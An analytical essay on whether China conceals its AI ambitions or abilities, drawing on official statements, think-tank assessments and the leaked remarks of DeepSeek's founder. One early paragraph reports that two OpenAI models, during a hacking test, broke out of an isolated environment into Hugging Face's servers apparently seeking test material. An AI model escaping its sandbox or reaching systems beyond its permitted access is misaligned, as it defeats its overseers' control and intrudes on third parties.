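Official warnings about AI have grown much stronger over 2026. At the Politburo session in April 2025, Xi had already warned of unprecedented risks and called for safe, reliable and controllable AI. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) republished a *People's Daily* interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about the dangers of AI far beyond human ability, under the heading "Better slow than sorry". In April, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, discussed AI in a *Qiushi* essay on threats to China. The passages that Trivium China (2026) quotes are about war. He thought AI's use in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran showed its "tremendous impact" on future warfare and civilisation.

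In a speech in Shanghai in July, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and said that it must always remain under human control. A week later, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote on *Qiushi*'s website about an incident that OpenAI had just disclosed. During a test of their hacking skills, two of its models had broken out of an isolated environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, apparently looking for material about the test. Zhong wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk, though some experts thought the fear exaggerated. He blamed the United States for leaving AI to the market and giving too little attention to safety.

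In September, researchers at the American company Anthropic warned that AI could escape human control and even cause human extinction. According to Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), China dismissed such warnings as "fearmongering" and worried more that people would use AI to tear society apart. Chen Yixin published another essay that weekend, listing six main risks from AI. One was a threat to the security of China's political regime, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026).

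Two months later, *Qiushi* itself raised the possibility of extinction. In its 16 November issue, an article by Qing Yuan (2026) on the problems of governing AI internationally said that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*, 智能爆发), Qing wrote, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. The English phrase usually means a runaway process in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take the Chinese more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". But elsewhere in the article Qing describes advanced AI agents as continually evolving by themselves, which favours the stronger reading.

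Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. That description is fair, but the warning is one sentence in a long article. Qing gives more space to deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, the gap between rich and poor countries, and American export controls, and does not ask anyone to slow down. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Xi's milder line about human control carries more authority, and later official writing has followed it. On 1 December Zhang Hongshi (2026), the head of a provincial academy of social sciences, quoted Xi's line in *People's Daily* and listed loss of control among the risks, but did not mention human survival.

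## Is China hiding its AI ambitions or abilities?

Few writers on AI seem to apply Deng's maxim to it by name. The Reuters journalists who used it in 2018 were writing about Made in China 2025. At least two recent pieces instead compare China's AI strategy to Mao's "encircling the cities from the countryside", his civil-war plan of building strength in the periphery before attacking the centre. They are QOSHE's *China’s Plan for Winning the AI Race Hinges on the Token Economy* (2026) and an essay by Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University.

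The suspicion that China is hiding its AI ambitions is easier to find than uses of Deng's phrase about AI, and a fictional character states it most clearly. In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, staged a debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing the United States to AGI, and a "Skeptic", who doubts it. The Skeptic quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's statement that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer replies that this is "just diplomatic rhetoric", meant to avoid alarming American policymakers any further. The Believer is accusing Beijing of hiding its intentions. Neither character claims that Chinese laboratories have secret models, because ChinaTalk deliberately left ability out of the debate.

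The Skeptic responds by pointing to the government's actions. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, Ernie, in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to offer it to the public, which would be odd if China were in a race. The industry ministry did fund projects labelled AGI, but they were aimed at data centres with just 1,024 chips each, and the ministry grouped AGI with the metaverse. ChinaTalk found the Skeptic more convincing about the government, but thought the Believer had a stronger case about company founders, several of whom say openly that they want to build AGI.

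Ding has since sounded less relaxed. In April 2026, according to Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026), he told a conference in Fuzhou that only independent innovation would give China's AI the confidence to "withstand any containment or suppression". A Believer could take this as a sign of the real policy, though a government that isn't racing to AGI could also want chips and software that Washington cannot cut off. Ding also made the remark in a public speech, so he wasn't hiding this goal.

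### A goal in published documents

The fullest case that Beijing wants AGI is the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (October 2025). It begins with the 2017 national AI plan, which listed mathematical models of "general artificial intelligence" among its research subjects. In 2020, the Beijing city government and two ministries backed a new institute to build "general intelligent agents" with the core mental abilities of a person. The city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI" in 2023, and Shanghai started a programme in April 2025 that divided AGI into subfields. Jamestown concludes that the Party treats frontier research and the spread of AI through the economy as parts of one strategy, so evidence that it is spreading AI does not count against its pursuit of frontier research.

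Despite the word "quietly" in the title, nearly all of this evidence comes from plans, speeches and notices that Chinese authorities published. If Jamestown has read them correctly, Beijing announced its goal and many foreigners missed it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that also considers AGI a goal of China's government, complained in May 2025 that the United States and its allies had no reliable system for tracking Chinese progress. Foreigners can therefore be surprised by a Chinese advance because they weren't tracking it.

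Jamestown's reading of the documents is less certain. Its evidence includes a contest in Inner Mongolia for innovative applications of "General Artificial Intelligence", but the Chinese term could easily mean general-purpose AI. Jamestown also concludes that the "AI+" plan of August 2025 "effectively designated applied AGI" as a national benchmark, but it infers this from passages about AI agents and large models.

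Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke had reached the opposite conclusion a month earlier. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), they wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and that its leaders had not made AGI a national target. They saw no sign of a state programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They attributed the government's enthusiasm for AI to its hope that the technology will help China move beyond low-cost exports.

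Later American assessments mostly agree. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, on adoption and on putting AI into cars, phones and robots. It counts DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu as exceptions who talk about AGI. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, likewise found Chinese officials preoccupied with widespread use of AI that they could monitor and steer. These assessments show where most of the visible effort goes, though they don't refute Jamestown's point that a country can pursue both goals. Brookings also notes that China has limited choice, because export controls and smaller budgets keep its companies from matching American computing power.

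### What concealment could gain

Beijing would have sensible reasons to hide an AGI programme, most obviously export controls. According to The Wire China, the Biden administration reportedly restricted chip exports partly to keep a lead in AGI, so announcing a race to AGI would strengthen the case for tighter controls. Releasing strong models can also invite restrictions. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, said in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) that Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 had set off discussion in Washington of blacklisting Chinese developers or stopping American companies from hosting their models. Cai thought the United States could in effect ban the models without announcing it, by raising the legal risk of using them.

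A second motive would be to avoid provoking an American sprint. American think tanks and commissions have already called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, and evidence of a Chinese one would strengthen their case. This motive is weaker than it was a few years ago, because a sprint has already started for other reasons and Chinese modesty can do little to stop it. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that the real race is among American companies, which cite the Chinese threat when they ask for more power plants, access to copyrighted material and an end to state regulation. Those companies therefore benefit if people believe that China's modesty is false.

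The strongest reason for secrecy is to protect illicit chip supplies. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* lists preventing large-scale chip smuggling as one of two conditions for the export controls to succeed. Anyone who has smuggled chips will want to hide the route and the quantity. But a developer can be secretive about its chips and open about its models, as the accusations against DeepSeek suggest, so secrecy about chips is poor evidence of a hidden model or a hidden plan.

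### Reasons to show strength

Companies that hide their abilities lose business. Brookings explains that Chinese developers give models away to win users and encourage others to build software around them, then sell services to that community. The method has worked. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on sites such as Hugging Face, and Airbnb's chief executive has said its customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei's published chip plans serve a similar purpose. TechInsights' *Huawei's Datacenter Chip Roadmap* (2026) treats them as part of Huawei's effort to compete with Nvidia.

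The government may also want to show strength. Three other Chinese laboratories announced models to rival OpenAI's o1 at about the time DeepSeek released R1, and CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* suggests that the government probably orchestrated the timing. But this was just before the Lunar New Year, and the companies could have been rushing to finish before the holiday without any government instructions.

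A transcript leaked in July 2026 gave outsiders an unusual chance to compare what a Chinese AI founder says in public and in private. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had spoken to potential investors behind closed doors that May for three hours and 44 minutes. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, noted that DeepSeek had not confirmed the transcript. 李 and 温 (2026) of China's National Business Daily, in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, wrote that an institutional investor in DeepSeek had vouched for the transcript.

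Liang's private ambitions matched his public ones. He had said publicly that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, and he told the investors that AGI was the company's only main line of work and that consumer and business products were by-products. He expected AI agents to lead to models that keep learning after release, which would in turn lead to models that develop their own successors.

He was gloomier about China's AI abilities than many foreign observers. He said the largest models in the world used about 800 billion parameters at a time, while the largest in China used tens of billions. He attributed every difference between the two countries' AI to computing power. DeepSeek had not found the point at which making models bigger stops improving them, because it had never had enough chips to get near it.

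Liang was raising money from investors, so he had reason to stress how much more computing power he needed. But he also had reason to impress them, and the remarks that caused trouble were about weaknesses. DeepSeek suspended a funding round after posts about its reliance on Nvidia and China's lag went viral, according to *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026). His remarks are good evidence about DeepSeek but much weaker evidence about the Chinese state, because he does not speak for it.

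Liang also explained why publishing models suits him. DeepSeek prices access so that its equipment pays for itself in ten months, and he thought nobody else could host the same models profitably at that price. Openness also helps him keep his researchers. Elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026) records his remark that it gives employees a sense of achievement and holds the company together. He called his team's stability the one thing he could not compromise on.

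### Does China overstate its strength?

Some Chinese writers play up the country's AI. *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑* (申 and 董, 2026), an August 2026 article by two researchers at Renmin University, put the gap between leading American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent and declared the two countries level. It first appeared in English in China Daily. A week earlier, the same newspaper ran a commentary, Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), which said that people increasingly saw China as a leading AI power that was no longer merely catching up. Officials who wanted foreigners to underrate Chinese AI would be unlikely to publish such claims in the state's main English-language newspaper.

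An outsider would then worry that China is weaker than it looks. Brookings suggests that some Chinese models may owe part of their performance to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale. A distilled model may score close to the original on a test even if its developer could not have built the original. Brookings considers distillation only part of the explanation, since Chinese laboratories have also published real technical advances that American AI leaders recognise.

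Nicholas Bequelin, a China specialist at Yale, thinks Americans exaggerate China's AI strength. In The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, he contrasts American talk of near parity with China's smaller capital markets, poorer consumers, limited computing power and difficulty in attracting foreign talent. Prominent Chinese figures have made similar points. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, an adviser to Beijing warned in The Korea Times' *China is right to celebrate DeepSeek success but AI race isn't over* (2025) that China should be sober about how far it still lagged.

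Cai's account is the most balanced of these. Cai thinks Chinese models still trail the best American ones, and Moonshot admitted as much in its technical report on Kimi K3. American private investment in AI was about 23 times China's in 2025, though Cai cautions that this leaves out Chinese state funds. Cai also says China is strengthening both frontier research and applications, and rejects the idea that it has chosen applications over research. Cai recommends "tiered openness", in which developers would share some technologies freely and protect their core achievements. This would mean more commercial secrecy than now, though Cai proposes it publicly, in an interview.

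### When does biding time pay?

Waiting helps a weaker competitor only if its relative position improves over time. Doshi's theory is that China keeps a low profile when American power looks overwhelming, which implies that it would do so in AI while it is short of chips. But the theory assumes that China can close the gap later, and in AI that depends on how the technology develops.

If progress stays fairly steady and developers can learn from whoever is ahead, a fast follower can let the leader pay for the expensive experiments, copy what works and sell it more cheaply. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told The Cipher Brief that DeepSeek followed this strategy and that it suited products where price matters most. In Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong argues that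 China is better at taking an invention "from 1 to 10" than at creating it, and that resilience may matter more than breakthroughs in a rivalry with the United States.

The same delay would leave China further behind if AI began to do much of the research that improves AI. Suppose that ability doubles every twelve months and China is six months behind. The leading American model is then about 1.4 times as capable as the Chinese one. If automated research shortened the doubling time to three months and China still followed six months later, the American model would be four times as capable. If only the leader sped up, the gap would keep growing. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the common American belief that the first country to reach AGI would win a permanent advantage. Even if the belief is false, it could affect Chinese policy, because leaders who shared it would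 see waiting as very dangerous.

The theory that China is hiding its abilities and biding its time is hard to reconcile with either view of when AGI will arrive. People who expect AGI soon, and expect the leader to pull further ahead, have the least reason to wait. People who doubt that AGI is near can wait, but they aren't in a race that they would need to hide. Liang is closer to the first group and wants to cut the lag to six months or even three, according to Ifeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026).

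Di is one of the doubters. In *China's AI Strategy*, a September 2025 essay for a Renmin University journal, he likens the American pursuit of AGI to a Daoist adept's quest for immortality and suspects that the "singularity" may never come. He expects the American AI bubble to burst. Meanwhile, he writes, China should use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt its AI, "even at a loss if necessary". He does advise patience on chips. Following the stages of Mao's theory of protracted war, he argues that China had to retreat after 2017, has now fought the United States to a stalemate and will probably counterattack within five years. Although this is a plan for biding time, Di, who is in frequent contact with government ministries, published it openly.

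The two ideas can still fit together. A government might expect AGI in ten or fifteen years, count on having its own advanced chips by then, and prefer not to attract attention until then. Or it might want to race now but lack the chips, and so lose nothing by speaking modestly. Both are plausible, and neither requires China to be stronger than it appears.

### Why denials prove little

Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked a panel in Washington why US-China relations had not become more unstable (AEI, 2025). If Xi believed what American laboratories say about AI, Krejsa said, he should find even a narrow American lead nearly intolerable. AEI answers that Chinese policymakers care more about spreading AI through the economy in the near term. A Believer would reply that a government with a secret programme would also try to look calm.

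Official denials reveal little about whether a government is concealing a race to AGI, because governments with nothing to hide also issue them when people keep asking. To illustrate with numbers that are not estimates about China, suppose that 100 out of 1,000 possible governments are concealing a race. If 90 per cent of those governments and 80 per cent of the others deny it, there are 90 denials from concealers and 720 from the rest. A denial therefore raises the chance of concealment only slightly, from 10 per cent to about 11 per cent (90 out of 810).

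Actions that a concealing government has reason to avoid are more informative. Suppose that a country's top laboratory would openly release its best model 20 per cent of the time under a concealing government and 60 per cent of the time under any other. Among the same 1,000 governments, there would be such a release under 20 concealers and 540 others. A release would therefore lower the chance of concealment from 10 per cent to 20 out of 560, or about 4 per cent. In both cases, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under the other.

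Outsiders may not know which of a laboratory's models is the best, so a laboratory that wanted to hide its strength could publish its second-best model and receive the same praise. If laboratories hiding their strength would release a merely good model 50 per cent of the time, and other laboratories 60 per cent of the time, seeing such a release lowers the chance of concealment only to about 8 per cent.

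Liang told the investors that DeepSeek would not keep a stronger version of a model for itself while publishing a weaker one. Because he said this privately, it deserves more weight than a press release. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) also reported that the company would probably keep its top models open. But Liang also said DeepSeek builds its models first for its own researchers, so they may have a better model than the public for some time before each release.

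A secret state project would not show up in company releases, but it would still need chips. Liang estimated that training a model as large as the world's largest would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, not counting chips for research.
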